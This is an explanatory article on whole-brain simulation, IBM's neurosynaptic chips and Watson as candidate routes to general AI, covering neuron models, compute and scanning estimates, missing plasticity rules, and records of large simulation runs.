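# Whole-brain simulation, neurosynaptic chips and IBM Watson as routes to general AI

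## The three programmes and what counts as evidence of general AI

Whole-brain simulation is the attempt to model all, or nearly all, of a brain's nerve cells on a computer. Neurosynaptic chips are IBM processors whose layout imitates nerve cells and the contacts between them. Watson is the IBM question-answering system that beat two champions of the American television quiz *Jeopardy!* in 2011. Between about 2008 and 2014, commentators often cited all three as signs that general AI was near. General AI means a system that can learn and carry out most intellectual tasks people can, rather than one kind of task. When IBM showed its first neurosynaptic chips in August 2011, Gizmodo's *IBM's “neurosynaptic” chips are the closest thing to a synthetic brain yet* opened with the question of whether true artificial intelligence was close, then turned to Watson's quiz victory earlier that year. Although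 Watson and the chips had little in common except that IBM made both, the article compared them, rating Watson a poor likeness of human thought and the chips a much better one.

### Who built what

In July 2005, Henry Markram, a neuroscientist at the Swiss federal institute of technology in Lausanne (EPFL), launched the best-known simulation effort, the Blue Brain Project, with IBM. His team set out to rebuild mammalian brain tissue cell by cell on an IBM Blue Gene supercomputer, beginning with a column of about 10,000 neurons from the cortex of a two-week-old rat. The eventual goal was a whole-brain model in which researchers could retrace how intelligence arises from the activity of cells. Markram later launched the European Human Brain Project.

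IBM announced its chip programme in November 2008. The company and five US universities had won $4.9 million from DARPA, the US Department of Defense's research agency, for the first phase of the SyNAPSE initiative. Dharmendra Modha of IBM led the work. PhysOrg's *IBM Seeks to Build the Computer of the Future* (2008) reports that IBM wanted to build machines that would rival the brain's low power consumption and small size and, in IBM's words, "approach mammalian-scale intelligence" in the long term. The best-known product was the TrueNorth chip of 2014. Modha's group also ran its own brain simulations on Blue Gene machines, so the simulation and chip programmes overlapped.

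David Ferrucci led the Watson team at IBM Research, a core of about 20 people. Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues (2010) explained in *Building Watson* that IBM wanted a public challenge to rival Deep Blue, its chess computer, but with clearer relevance to its business. The team chose open-domain question answering, in which the machine had to answer questions in ordinary language on any subject within seconds, using its own stored material and no live web search. The team called the software architecture DeepQA. Ferrucci (2013) recalled that Watson won on 14 January 2011 in front of an IBM audience, after almost four years of work. The public saw the match a month later.

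### Three separate arguments

The argument for brain simulation as a route to general AI is that a human brain has general intelligence, so a close enough working copy should have it too, even if its builders have no theory of intelligence. This is hard to fault in principle, at least for anyone who accepts that the physical workings of the brain produce its abilities. The difficulty is knowing how close the copy must be. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, treat it as an open question which biological details a faithful copy needs, with candidates including particular proteins, hormones and glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells. Not everyone who ran such simulations held this view. Modha's group did not expect cognition to appear in its models unprompted, and wanted to use them to test theories.

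The argument for neurosynaptic chips is based on how they compute. A conventional computer moves data between memory and a separate processor, which takes time and energy, while brain tissue stores and processes information in the same place. Hardware that keeps memory beside processing should therefore need less power, and engineers can test this by measuring its power use. A stronger version of the argument is that brain-like hardware will also bring brain-like abilities, which power measurements can't test. A chip full of artificial neurons does nothing useful until someone works out which connections to load into it, and that is the hard part on an ordinary computer as well.

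The case for Watson is that much of what an educated person can do depends on knowing things, so a machine that stores enough text, and can find and weigh the right passage, might turn out competent at almost anything. It depends on whether covering many topics amounts to performing many kinds of task. Watson's topics were very broad, and Ferrucci's team counted 2,500 different types of answer in a sample of 20,000 clues. But the task hardly varied, since Watson always received a short written clue and gave a short answer, usually a fact. IBM and the show's producers left out clues with pictures or sound, and clues that the host has to explain aloud. Ferrucci and colleagues wrote that the contest did not address every aspect of question answering.

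### Neurons, and the simplest useful model of one

Brain simulations and neurosynaptic chips are both based on the biology of neurons, or nerve cells. A neuron receives input through branches called dendrites and holds a voltage across its outer membrane. When that voltage crosses a critical level, the cell sends a spike, an electrical pulse of about a millisecond, down a fibre called the axon. The axon meets other neurons at synapses, where the spike releases chemicals that raise the receiving cell's voltage (an excitatory synapse) or lower it (an inhibitory one). A human brain has tens of billions of neurons and roughly 100 trillion synapses.

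The strength and number of synapses change with activity. Neuroscientists call this plasticity, and learning and memory depend on it. In one well-studied form, a synapse grows stronger if the sending cell tends to fire just before the receiving cell, and weaker if it tends to fire just after.

A connectome is a map of which neurons connect to which, at the level of single synapses. Anatomists make one from dead tissue, typically by cutting it into slices tens of nanometres thick and imaging each slice, so the map shows the connections at only one moment. Zanichelli and colleagues point out that most connectomes also lack the molecular detail that determines how strong each synapse is.

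Modellers then have to choose how much detail to keep about each cell. Markram's team used compartment models, which divide the neuron into electrically linked parts so that its branches can behave differently. A point neuron has no shape. It sums its inputs and fires when the sum crosses a threshold. The most common kind is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, and versions of it run in many large simulations and on neurosynaptic chips.

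Neuronal Dynamics' *Integrate-And-Fire Models*, a textbook chapter, derives the equation from a simple circuit. The membrane stores charge, like a capacitor of capacitance $C$, and lets some of it leak away through a resistance $R$. Write $u$ for the voltage, $u_{rest}$ for its resting value and $I$ for the input current. Then

$$\tau_m \frac{du}{dt} = -[u(t) - u_{rest}] + R\,I(t), \qquad \tau_m = RC.$$

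The bracketed term is the leak, which pulls the voltage back towards rest. The last term is the input, which pushes it away. The time constant $\tau_m$ determines how quickly both act, and is around 10 milliseconds (ms) in a typical neuron. The equation doesn't produce spikes, so the model adds a rule that records a spike when $u$ reaches the threshold $\vartheta$ and then resets $u$ to $u_r$.

Values from models of the fruit fly make a convenient example. *Connectomic analysis of taste circuits in Drosophila* lists a resting and reset voltage of −52 millivolts (mV), a threshold of −45 mV and a pause of 2.2 ms after each spike. *Reverse Engineering and Robotics as Tools for Analyzing Neural Circuits* gives a resistance of 10 megaohms and a capacitance of 2 nanofarads, which multiply to a time constant of 20 ms. Now feed this neuron a steady current of 1 nanoampere. $RI$ is 10 mV, so the voltage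 heads for −42 mV, which is 3 mV past the threshold. With $t$ in milliseconds, it climbs as

$$u(t) = -52 + 10\left(1 - e^{-t/20}\right)\ \text{mV}.$$

- After 5 ms the voltage is −49.8 mV, after 10 ms it is −48.1 mV, and after 20 ms it is −45.7 mV. The climb slows because the leak grows with distance from rest.
- It reaches −45 mV after about 24.1 ms, and the neuron fires. The general formula for this time, which *Structure-Preserving Leaky Integrate-and-Fire Dynamics on Arbitrary Time Scales* (2026) sets out, is $\tau_m \ln\frac{u_\infty - u_r}{u_\infty - \vartheta}$, where $u_\infty$ is the voltage the neuron is heading for. Here that comes to $20 \ln(10/3)$.
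- The voltage drops back to −52 mV, stays there for 2.2 ms and starts to climb again. One cycle takes 26.3 ms, so the neuron fires about 38 times a second.

With half the current, the voltage would reach only −47 mV and the neuron would never fire. With twice the current, it would fire about 92 times a second.

In a network, the input comes from other neurons' spikes. The fly model assigns each synapse a weight of 0.275 mV, so input worth at least 26 excitatory synapses has to arrive close together to raise a resting neuron the 7 mV to threshold. With cells this simple, almost everything a network does has to come from its connections. In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) connected more than 125,000 such neurons according to the connectome of an adult fruit fly's brain. They used predictions of which cells excite and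 which inhibit, and the model had a single free parameter.

### Simulation and emulation

Zanichelli and colleagues take over a distinction that Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom drew in their 2008 roadmap for whole-brain emulation. A simulation reproduces a system's outputs, given the same inputs and starting conditions, whatever goes on inside it. An emulation reproduces the outputs by reproducing the internal causes, at a chosen level of detail. (In project names and reports of computer runs, "simulation" is looser and covers any computer model of neural activity.)

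Their example is a language model trained on someone's diary, which may imitate the writer's style and opinions convincingly. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, the model will most likely invent a plausible answer, whereas an emulation of the writer's brain would retrieve the memory or report that there is none. A diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain. Many different inner workings are consistent with the same diary, and they would give different answers only to questions it does not cover.

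The distinction between emulation and simulation matters for general AI because an accurate emulation of a human brain would have general abilities by construction, while a simulation is known to reproduce only the outputs that someone has checked. Zanichelli and colleagues also set a minimum that a model must meet to be a candidate for faithful emulation. They grade models on their wiring, share of neurons, cell types, plasticity, detail within each neuron, time resolution and neuromodulation, the chemical signalling that changes how whole circuits respond. They reserve "whole brain" for models with at least 90% of the neurons in the original. How closely a candidate matches the living brain is a separate measurement.

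### The standard of evidence

General AI does not have to emulate anything. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind framework, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) look at what a system can accomplish and leave open how it does so. They trace the term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud and a 2007 book by Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin, whose description of AGI already included the ability to learn to solve problems that were unknown when the system was built.

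Later definitions differ. OpenAI's, one of many collected in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), describes systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult across ten abilities. The AI researcher François Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. Whether a system counts as AGI can depend on the definition used. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) tested the claim that current generative AI is already AGI against five families of definition, using evidence from 2024 and 2025, and found that only the performance-based family supported it.

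The choice of definition matters less for the systems of 2008 to 2014, because nearly all the definitions require breadth and most require learning. Evidence for general AI should therefore be breadth across tasks, learning of new tasks, or a demonstrated path from the present result to these. Size, energy efficiency and success at a single task are real achievements, but they don't meet these criteria.

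Success at a single task does not count as evidence of general AI, even when the task is as hard for people as *Jeopardy!*. Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) explains why with the example of an engineer who studies one type of IQ-test question, works out a solution and writes it as a program. The program may score well, but the intelligence on display is the engineer's. The "Levels of AGI" scheme of Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, reproduced in *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024), accordingly lists Watson beside Siri and Alexa under "Competent Narrow AI".

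The "demonstrated path" clause guards against an old mistake that the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus called the first-step fallacy, the assumption that any impressive program lies on a continuous path to general intelligence. His brother Stuart compared it to counting the first monkey up a tree as progress towards a moon landing. Mitchell (2021) revives the term in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, where the examples include IBM's description of Watson as "a first step into cognitive systems" and a description of OpenAI's language model GPT-3 as a step towards general intelligence.

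Later results have undermined the GPT-3 example. On the scale of Hendrycks and colleagues, where 100% means AGI, its successors GPT-4 and GPT-5 scored 27% and 57%, and newer models have since surpassed both. So a "first step" claim can be right. The evidence for such a claim is a series of results in which one general method handles more kinds of task with each version. A single result accompanied by a promise is much weaker evidence.

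The most direct evidence would come from the protocol that Burnell and colleagues propose, in which AI systems and a broad sample of adults do the same private tasks, covering ten mental faculties, under the same conditions. Nobody seems to have run a test like this on Blue Brain, TrueNorth or Watson, so the case for them has to rest on seven kinds of indirect evidence.

- A calculation of how much computing a brain needs can show that a goal is out of reach, or that hardware is no longer the obstacle. It gives no help with what to run on the hardware.
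- A scale run, with as many model neurons as a cat or a human has, proves that the machine and the code can carry the load. If the wiring is largely guesswork, the number of neurons is no guide to what the model can do.
- A test against a living animal is stronger, because the model can fail it. From 106 cell types, Shiu and colleagues' fly model picked out 11 that should trigger a feeding movement, and 10 of them did so when the team switched them on with light in real flies. That is good evidence that the model has captured a circuit. It bears on the emulation of small brains and hardly at all on general AI, since the connections in the model do not change with experience.
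- A bench measurement settles how fast, accurate or frugal a chip is on one workload.
- A contest pits a machine against strong human players under public rules, which makes the result hard to dress up. It still covers one task, usually with few trials. Ferrucci's team warned before the match that a handful of games would not be a statistically meaningful test of question answering.
- A record of use shows whether an ability survives outside the conditions its builders chose. It comes closest to a test of breadth, because a system that needs new engineering for every new job is not general. Sales figures are a poor substitute, as they also reflect price and marketing.
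- A forecast shows what an informed person believed at the time. It says more about the forecaster's judgement than about the technology, and even that only after the date has passed.

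## What a whole-brain simulation would need: estimates from theory

In May 2007, specialists in neuroscience, brain scanning and computing met in Oxford to discuss what copying a human brain onto a computer would take. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) turned the discussion into a roadmap, *Whole Brain Emulation*, that later estimates still start from. The builders would need an inventory of the brain's parts and the rules for how each part responds to its neighbours, but not a theory of intelligence.

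Whole-brain emulation only works if there is some level of detail below which the particulars stop mattering, a condition that Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation. Computers meet this condition, so a programmer can emulate an old games console by reproducing its stored bits and instructions while ignoring the currents in its transistors. In a turbulent fluid, by contrast, nobody can predict the large swirls without modelling the small ones. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that whole-brain emulation is infeasible if brains resemble turbulence in this respect.

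### Eleven levels of detail

The computing speed and memory that a simulation needs depend on how much detail it includes. Sandberg and Bostrom adapted a scale of detail from John Fiala and estimated what simulating a human brain would require for most levels of the scale. They measured speed in floating-point operations (single additions or multiplications) per second, or FLOP/s.

| Level | What the model tracks | Speed (FLOP/s) | Memory (bytes) |
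|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Abstract information processing, as in classic AI | no estimate | no estimate |
| 2 | Brain regions and the links between them | no estimate | $3 \times 10^{7}$ |
| 3 | Average activity of groups of neurons | $10^{15}$ | $5 \times 10^{13}$ |
| 4 | Spiking neurons and the state of each synapse | $10^{18}$ | $8 \times 10^{15}$ |
| 5 | Voltages, currents and ion channels in each compartment | $10^{22}$ | $10^{16}$ |
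| 6 | Concentrations of metabolites and neurotransmitters | $10^{25}$ | $10^{18}$ |
| 7 | Concentrations of proteins, and gene activity | $10^{26}$ | $10^{19}$ |
| 8 | States of protein complexes | $10^{27}$ | $10^{20}$ |
| 9 | Where in the cell those complexes sit | $10^{30}$ | $10^{21}$ |
| 10 | Single molecules | $10^{43}$ | $3 \times 10^{26}$ |
| 11 | Quantum interactions | no estimate | no estimate |

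The level 5 estimate multiplies $10^{15}$ compartments by 1,000 operations per update and 10,000 updates a second. The estimates are order-of-magnitude guesses, and at least one contains an arithmetic error. The level 4 factors ($10^{15}$ connections, 10 operations, 1,000 updates a second) multiply to $10^{19}$, but the stated total is $10^{18}$.

Level 1 needs comparatively little computing but requires an understanding of how thinking works. At level 10 the mechanics of the parts are well understood, but the computing demand is 25 orders of magnitude above level 4. In an informal poll at the workshop, the consensus seemed to be that emulation would need something between levels 4 and 6, a range that spans a factor of ten million in computing speed. Two participants were more hopeful about more abstract models, and two suspected that the first emulations might need level 8 or 9. A later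 forecasting model from the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford treated the level as a random quantity centred on detailed electrophysiology, and based that choice on the workshop's consensus. A good deal of later calculation therefore rests on this informal poll.

### The minimum for an emulation

The 2025 report looks for a floor rather than a range. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, the website version, list what a "minimal brain emulation" must have:

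- approximately all of the brain's neurons
- wiring that follows an accurate connectome
- a diversity of cell types
- neurons at least as detailed as point neurons
- time steps fine enough to follow spikes

The website also defines "whole brain" more strictly than the full report, requiring 95% of the neurons across 95% of the brain's volume instead of 90% of the neurons.

The website's list omits plasticity and neuromodulation. A model of a human brain could therefore qualify as a minimal emulation but be unable to learn, and so fail to meet most definitions of general AI. In *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, Schons sets stricter requirements for what he calls a biologically faithful emulation. It must grow and prune connections as a brain does, divide each neuron into compartments, include non-neuronal cells and interacting neuromodulators, and have a virtual body. He places this somewhere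 between levels 5 and 7 of the roadmap.

### A worked estimate for the human brain

A human brain has about 86 billion neurons. The number of synapses is much less certain. Zanichelli and colleagues give a range of 100 to 1,000 trillion, and Schons's best guess is an average of 2,000 per neuron, which makes about $1.7 \times 10^{14}$. Recordings from patients typically show average firing rates of 0.5 to 4 spikes a second at baseline, and 10 to 20 or more in some cortical neurons during tasks. With an average of 2 spikes a second, the brain's synapses handle

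$$1.7 \times 10^{14} \times 2 = 3.4 \times 10^{14} \text{ events per second.}$$

Take point neurons first, in a program that updates a synapse only when a spike arrives.

- Allow 10 operations per synaptic event, the roadmap's figure for a connection at level 4. The synapses then cost $3.4 \times 10^{15}$ FLOP/s.
- A leaky integrate-and-fire neuron takes 4 to 40 operations per millisecond. At 10, all the neurons together cost $8.6 \times 10^{14}$ FLOP/s.
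- The total is about $4 \times 10^{15}$ FLOP/s. At 20 spikes a second it would be about $3.5 \times 10^{16}$.
- At the roadmap's 8 bytes per connection, the synapses fill 1.4 petabytes (a petabyte is $10^{15}$ bytes). The neurons, with about six numbers each, add only 2 terabytes.

El Capitan, an American supercomputer, runs at $1.74 \times 10^{18}$ FLOP/s and has 5.4 petabytes of fast memory. It has around 400 times the speed this model requires but only four times the memory.

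The more detailed scenario of Zanichelli and colleagues gives each neuron five compartments and uses the Hodgkin-Huxley equations to model the opening and closing of ion channels in each one. Synapses strengthen or weaken briefly with use, and the program updates every synapse at every time step, typically 0.1 milliseconds, whether or not a spike has arrived. A 2026 memo, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, estimates that this scenario needs $1.4 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP/s in total and attributes 98% of that to synapses.

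- The neurons' 2% is $2.8 \times 10^{17}$ FLOP/s, or about 650 operations per compartment per millisecond. That fits the range in the full report, from a few hundred to well over a thousand.
- The rest comes to about 8 operations per synapse per time step: $1.7 \times 10^{14} \times 10{,}000 \times 8 \approx 1.4 \times 10^{19}$.
- The memo allows 3 to 5 petabytes for the state of the synapses, which is 18 to 29 bytes each.

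The firing rate does not affect this total, because the program does the same work for a silent synapse as for a busy one. If it updated synapses only when spikes arrived, they would need only $3.4 \times 10^{16}$ FLOP/s, even at a generous 100 operations per event. Neurons would then account for most of the total of about $3 \times 10^{17}$ FLOP/s. Zanichelli and colleagues expect event-driven updating to reduce the computation in this scenario by several orders of magnitude. That is hard to reconcile with the synapses' 98% share of the computation, since removing them altogether would reduce the total by a factor of only 50.

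For a human brain, the website gives about $10^{19}$ FLOP/s and 1 to 3 petabytes of memory, close to the clock-driven sum above. For a mouse, the two versions of the report both give 1 to 2 terabytes of memory, but the full report gives about $10^{14}$ FLOP/s and the website gives $5 \times 10^{15}$ to $10^{16}$. The most likely explanation is that the lower figure leaves out the synapses, since it matches the full report's estimate of 0.3 to 4 million FLOP/s per neuron multiplied by 70 million neurons.

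The roadmap's level 5 estimate is about a thousand times higher than the estimate for the five-compartment model, mostly because Sandberg and Bostrom assumed around 10,000 compartments per neuron. Zanichelli and colleagues also allow for more than five compartments, and mention models that might need hundreds.

### Why memory is the bottleneck

Each synapse update in the clock-driven model takes about 8 operations and requires the processor to fetch at least 8 bytes, which is roughly one operation per byte. Modern chips can do many more operations than that in the time it takes to fetch a byte, so the arithmetic units spend most of their time waiting for data. Reading 1.4 petabytes of synapses 10,000 times a second means moving $1.4 \times 10^{19}$ bytes a second.

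Connections between chips add to the difficulty, because a spike has to reach some 2,000 other neurons on time, many of them on other chips. This is a large part of why the biggest human-scale run, on about 14,000 graphics processors (GPUs), was up to 119 times slower than real time.

For decades, processing speed has grown faster than memory and the bandwidth between chips. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, peak processing speed has grown about threefold every two years, memory bandwidth 1.6-fold and the bandwidth between chips 1.4-fold. El Capitan is about 42,400 times as fast as Japan's Earth Simulator of 2004 but has 540 times the memory capacity.

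A computer's advertised speed can therefore overstate how fast it would simulate a brain. Zanichelli and colleagues suggest that a human brain could be simulated on xAI's Colossus, a cluster of 100,000 Nvidia H100 processors with a theoretical speed above $10^{20}$ FLOP/s. But according to the memo, brain simulations can't use the H100's tensor cores, the matrix-multiplication circuits that account for most of its advertised speed. Without them, each chip reaches $6.7 \times 10^{13}$ FLOP/s, and the clock-driven five-compartment model would need about 200,000 chips. Event-driven updating removes most of the arithmetic and data traffic, but the synapses would still take up three petabytes, enough to fill the memory of 37,500 H100s with 80 gigabytes each.

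Open Philanthropy acknowledges in its study of the brain's computing power that FLOP/s is a narrow measure for this reason. It also considers how much computing would be enough to perform any cognitive task the brain can perform, by whatever method. That could be far less than an emulation would need.

### Scanning a brain and recording its activity

A whole-brain simulation needs data about a real brain as well as a large enough computer. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) identifies experimental data as the main barrier to better models, ahead of hardware and algorithms.

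A microscope has to resolve 10 to 20 nanometres in every direction to trace the thinnest nerve fibres. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, cites a 2023 estimate by the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, that 20 electron microscopes running continuously would need about five years to image a mouse brain, or 100 microscope-years. A human brain is about 2,400 times larger, so it would need about 240,000 microscope-years. Zanichelli and colleagues give a similar estimate of 30,000 microscopes working for a decade, or 300,000 microscope-years.

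A newer technique, expansion microscopy, swells the tissue in a gel to many times its size so that cheaper light microscopes can make out synapses. It can also label particular proteins. The most advanced system of this kind took 6.5 hours to image a thousandth of a cubic millimetre, and at that speed a human brain would take 900,000 microscope-years. The memo estimates that faster optics, which don't yet have the necessary resolution, could cut this to about 16,000.

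Storing the images at a resolution of 10 nanometres would take 2 to 2.8 zettabytes for a human brain and about 1 exabyte for a mouse brain, according to the full report. A zettabyte is a billion terabytes, or 1,000 exabytes. The website's figures are half as large, at 1 to 1.4 zettabytes and 0.5 exabytes. The full report assumes two bytes for each point in the image, while the website's figure for the human brain matches one byte per point. Compression could shrink the files by a factor of up to 128, which would reduce the human brain images to about 20 exabytes.

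After imaging, software traces each neuron from slice to slice and people correct its mistakes. The cost per reconstructed neuron has fallen from about \$16,500 for the first worm connectome, published in 1986, to \$214 for the fruit fly and about \$100 for larval zebrafish. These low costs don't carry over to mammals, whose neurons are longer and more tangled. Schons puts the cost for rodents at about \$1,000 per neuron, and a single complex mouse neuron can take 40 hours to correct. Even at \$100 per neuron, a human brain would cost \$8.6 trillion. The total would have to fall to 10 cents per neuron, or \$8.6 billion, to be comparable with past scientific megaprojects. Cheaper correction is plausible, since a recent Google system raised throughput 84-fold on high-quality images. So far, the largest human sample imaged at this resolution is about one cubic millimetre. It contains some 16,000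 cells, of which people had checked only 104 in the original release.

Recording activity is harder still, because it has to happen in a living brain. No team has recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once. The best recordings cover about 80% of neurons in larval zebrafish and half in the worm *C. elegans*, usually at rates too slow to separate individual spikes. In people, surgeons can insert electrodes that pick up hundreds of cells. The optical methods that record a million neurons in a mouse can't be used in humans because they require genetic modification and access to the exposed brain. Sampling every neuron in a human brain 200 times a second would produce about 17 trillion measurements a second. Zanichelli and colleagues think recording on that scale will probably never be possible, so anyone building a human emulation would have to infer most of the activity from the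 brain's structure.

### What a wiring map leaves open

That inference is difficult because the same wiring can produce many kinds of behaviour. In the fly model described earlier, a resting neuron needs 26 inputs to fire. With the same wiring diagram, doubling the weight of each synapse would cut that number to 13, and if the synapses were inhibitory, no number of inputs would make the neuron fire.

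Most connectomes leave out the receptors at each synapse and the ion channels in each membrane, so modellers have to estimate the values that depend on them. They can adjust these values until the model's activity matches recordings. But different sets of values often produce the same output, so a good match doesn't prove the values are right. To choose between these sets, experimenters would have to switch particular neurons on and off and see which version of the model predicts the result.

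Some evidence suggests that structure can stand in for part of this. In a 2021 study that Zanichelli and colleagues describe as a landmark, Holler and colleagues measured the strength of synapses in slices of mouse cortex, then imaged the same tissue, and found that larger synapses were reliably stronger. If similar regularities hold for other properties, software could learn them from small samples that have been both measured and imaged, then apply them to a whole brain. Schons calls this the most promising path but says it might fail entirely. A harder test would be to read a memory from dead tissue. Carboncopies, a group that promotes whole-brain emulation, describes a \$100,000 prize for the first decoding of a non-trivial memory from static brain data. Nobody had won it by December 2025.

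### The missing rules of plasticity

Zanichelli and colleagues leave long-term plasticity out of both scenarios for which they estimate requirements, and they state that the resulting emulations could not form new memories. An input's effect on a point neuron's voltage fades within tens of milliseconds, and short-term changes at synapses fade within seconds. Only long-term plasticity leaves a lasting trace. Without it, the network drifts back to its earlier condition once the activity dies down, and later responds as if that activity had not happened. The memo describes this as a frozen-weights approximation that should behave plausibly for seconds or minutes.

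The omission matters for general AI. Sandberg and Bostrom ranked levels of success, and a "species generic" emulation, one that behaves as humans typically do, must show the full human capacity to learn. A model that cannot learn can reach only the level below, where it produces recognisable brain activity such as the patterns of sleep or waking.

Adding plasticity would increase the computing load, but the larger problem is that nobody knows its rules well enough. Modellers have equations for how a synapse changes under particular patterns of stimulation in the laboratory, but they don't know whether these hold for natural activity over days. To find out, researchers would need to watch individual synapses change in an intact brain. The microscopes that resolve every synapse destroy the tissue, so each sample can be imaged only once. Slow changes also depend on gene activity and protein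 synthesis, which the usual equations leave out. For example, benzodiazepines impair memory formation, but a standard plasticity rule has no term for a drug's effect.

As a remedy, the memo proposes a large set of measurements on cultured neurons, each showing how a cell of a known type and state changes after known inputs. A million measurements might cost \$100 million, and a hundred million might cost \$5 to 10 billion. The memo's author made these rough estimates with help from an AI model, and no one knows how many measurements would be enough. The rules governing these changes probably differ much less between people than the wiring does, so most of the money might need to be spent only once.

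### How much detail is enough

People who expect fairly simple neuron models to suffice appeal to scale separation. The chemistry of a synapse is intricate, but a short formula may capture its effect on the next cell well enough. In many situations, models with two to five compartments seem to capture how a neuron's branches interact with its cell body. The memo adds that patients who lose large amounts of brain tissue can still think and speak, which suggests that moment-to-moment processing tolerates a lot of error. That last argument is weaker than it looks, because losing some parts while the rest work normally differs from getting every part slightly wrong.

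Fiala disagreed at the 2007 workshop. He thought level 4 might be enough to record what makes one brain different from another, but that capturing what a brain's cells compute would probably take level 6 or deeper, because ion channels, signalling molecules inside the cell, changes in proteins and the randomness of synapses all contribute to the computation. Even stimulating a single neuron can influence an animal's decision about what it has sensed. Worms that lack particular neuropeptides, which are slow chemical messengers, show many behavioural defects. Chemistry therefore affects behaviour, but a model may not have to track every molecule, since a modulator's effect might reduce to one number that scales the strength of many synapses.

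Part of the disagreement is about the goal. Preserving a particular person would require reproducing that person's memories and temperament, and perhaps the hormones and body that shape them. General AI would require only a typical human mind that can learn. The copying could then be somewhat less exact, but the simulation would still need working plasticity rules, and the evidence that molecular detail matters is strongest for those rules.

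Sandberg and Bostrom proposed finding the necessary level of detail by experiment. Researchers would build the most detailed model they could, simplify it step by step, and note when its behaviour starts to change. Zanichelli and colleagues recommend starting with worms, flies and larval zebrafish, where one team could collect wiring, activity and molecular data from the same animal. Success in these animals would not show whether the same level of detail is enough for a mammal.

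## Simulations run at the scale of animal and human brains

Since 2006, supercomputing teams have run networks with roughly as many model neurons as a mouse, a cat or a person has, using statistical rules to fill in unmapped connections. Modha's group at IBM started at the scale of small mammals. Modha (2009), in *Archives for 2009*, lists networks of 8 million neurons in December 2006 (40% of mouse scale), 56 million in April 2007 (rat scale) and 200 million in March 2009 (1% of human scale). The table compares five later runs. The slowdown factor is computing time divided by the biological time simulated.

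| Run | Neurons | Synapses | Neuron model | Source of the wiring | Machine | Slowdown factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM cat-scale cortex, 2009 | 1 to 1.6 billion | 8.6 to 10 trillion | point neurons | statistics from cat cortex | Dawn, 147,456 processors | 100 to 1,000 |
| IBM $10^{14}$-synapse network, 2012 | 530 billion | 137 trillion | simplified neurons of the TrueNorth chip | random within 77 regions, macaque-inspired between them | Sequoia, 1.57 million cores | 1,542 |
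| K computer network, 2013 | 1.73 billion | 10.4 trillion | point neurons | random | K computer, 82,944 processors | 2,400 |
| Mouse cortex, November 2025 | about 9 million | 26 billion | hundreds of compartments per neuron | databases of mouse cell types and connections | Fugaku, about 158,000 nodes | up to 32 |
| GPU test network, December 2025 | 230 million | 2.6 trillion | point neurons | random | Leonardo, 1,024 GPUs | – |

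IBM gave two sets of figures for the 2009 network. Its announcement reported 1 billion neurons and 10 trillion synapses, while Modha's caption to a chart of the group's runs lists 1.62 billion neurons and 8.61 trillion synapses. The network modeled the cortex and the thalamus, which relays signals to and from the cortex, and its synapses could change strength. The accounts differ more on speed. IBM's announcement, as reported in Scientific Computing World's *Computer under development based on insights from human brain*, called the simulation "near real-time". Modha's page says it ran 100 to 1,000 times slower than real time, though one passage gives 83 times.

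In 2012 the group reached $1.37 \times 10^{14}$ synapses, which is within the range of published estimates for a human brain. Wong, Preissl and colleagues (2012) were testing the design of the TrueNorth chip, and they wrote in *10¹⁴* that this was not a biologically realistic simulation of a human brain. The network had six times as many neurons as a human brain but, because of the chip's layout, only about 256 synapses per neuron, while cortical neurons have thousands. Each experiment simulated half a second of activity in 500 steps of one millisecond and took about 13 minutes. Modha later estimated that running the network in real time would require 12 gigawatts, compared with 20 watts for a brain.

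RIKEN's *Largest neuronal network simulation achieved using K computer* (2013) described the K computer network as the largest general simulation of its kind to date. OIST, an institute in Okinawa that took part, said the network beat the previous record by 6% in neurons and 16% in synapses. That record was IBM's cat-scale run, so the team evidently did not count the 2012 network, which had 300 times as many neurons as theirs. Neuron counts are of little use for comparing simulations without the neuron model and the number of connections.

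The human-scale run mentioned earlier, which used about 14,000 GPUs and was up to 119 times slower than real time, was Fudan University's "digital twin brain". Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues (2025) point out in *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs* that its software handles networks on the order of $10^{10}$ neurons without storing information about individual synapses. This saves a lot of memory, but it also means the network cannot store a lasting change in an individual synapse.

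The mouse cortex simulation has the fewest neurons in the table but by far the most detail per neuron. According to GeekWire (2025), researchers in Japan and at the Allen Institute in Seattle built it from the institute's databases and modelled each neuron as a tree of hundreds of compartments. Its nine million neurons contain at least 1.8 billion compartments, slightly more than the number of whole neurons simulated on the K computer. The simulation covers 86 brain regions, according to RIKEN's *One of World's Most Detailed Virtual Brain Simulations* (2025). Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute said that even much smaller simulations at this level of detail often run thousands of times slower than real time. He thinks a whole macaque brain, with 6 billion neurons, would fit on the machine that ran the mouse simulation.

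### How a run works

*Spiking network simulation code for petascale computers* (Kunkel, Schmidt and colleagues, 2014) describes the procedure for the K computer, using the open-source simulator NEST. The final network, with 1.86 billion neurons and 11.1 trillion synapses, was slightly larger than the one in the press release.

1. The software deals out the neurons to the processors in turn, like cards, so that each processor gets about 22,400. Four-fifths are excitatory and the rest inhibitory.
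2. Each neuron gets 6,000 inputs. A random-number generator picks the senders from the whole network, and the processor that holds the receiving neuron also stores the synapse.
3. Each processor advances its own neurons in steps of 0.1 milliseconds, using an integrate-and-fire equation, and notes which ones fire.
4. Every 1.5 milliseconds, the processors send each other lists of the neurons that have fired. They can wait that long because every spike in the model takes 1.5 milliseconds to arrive.
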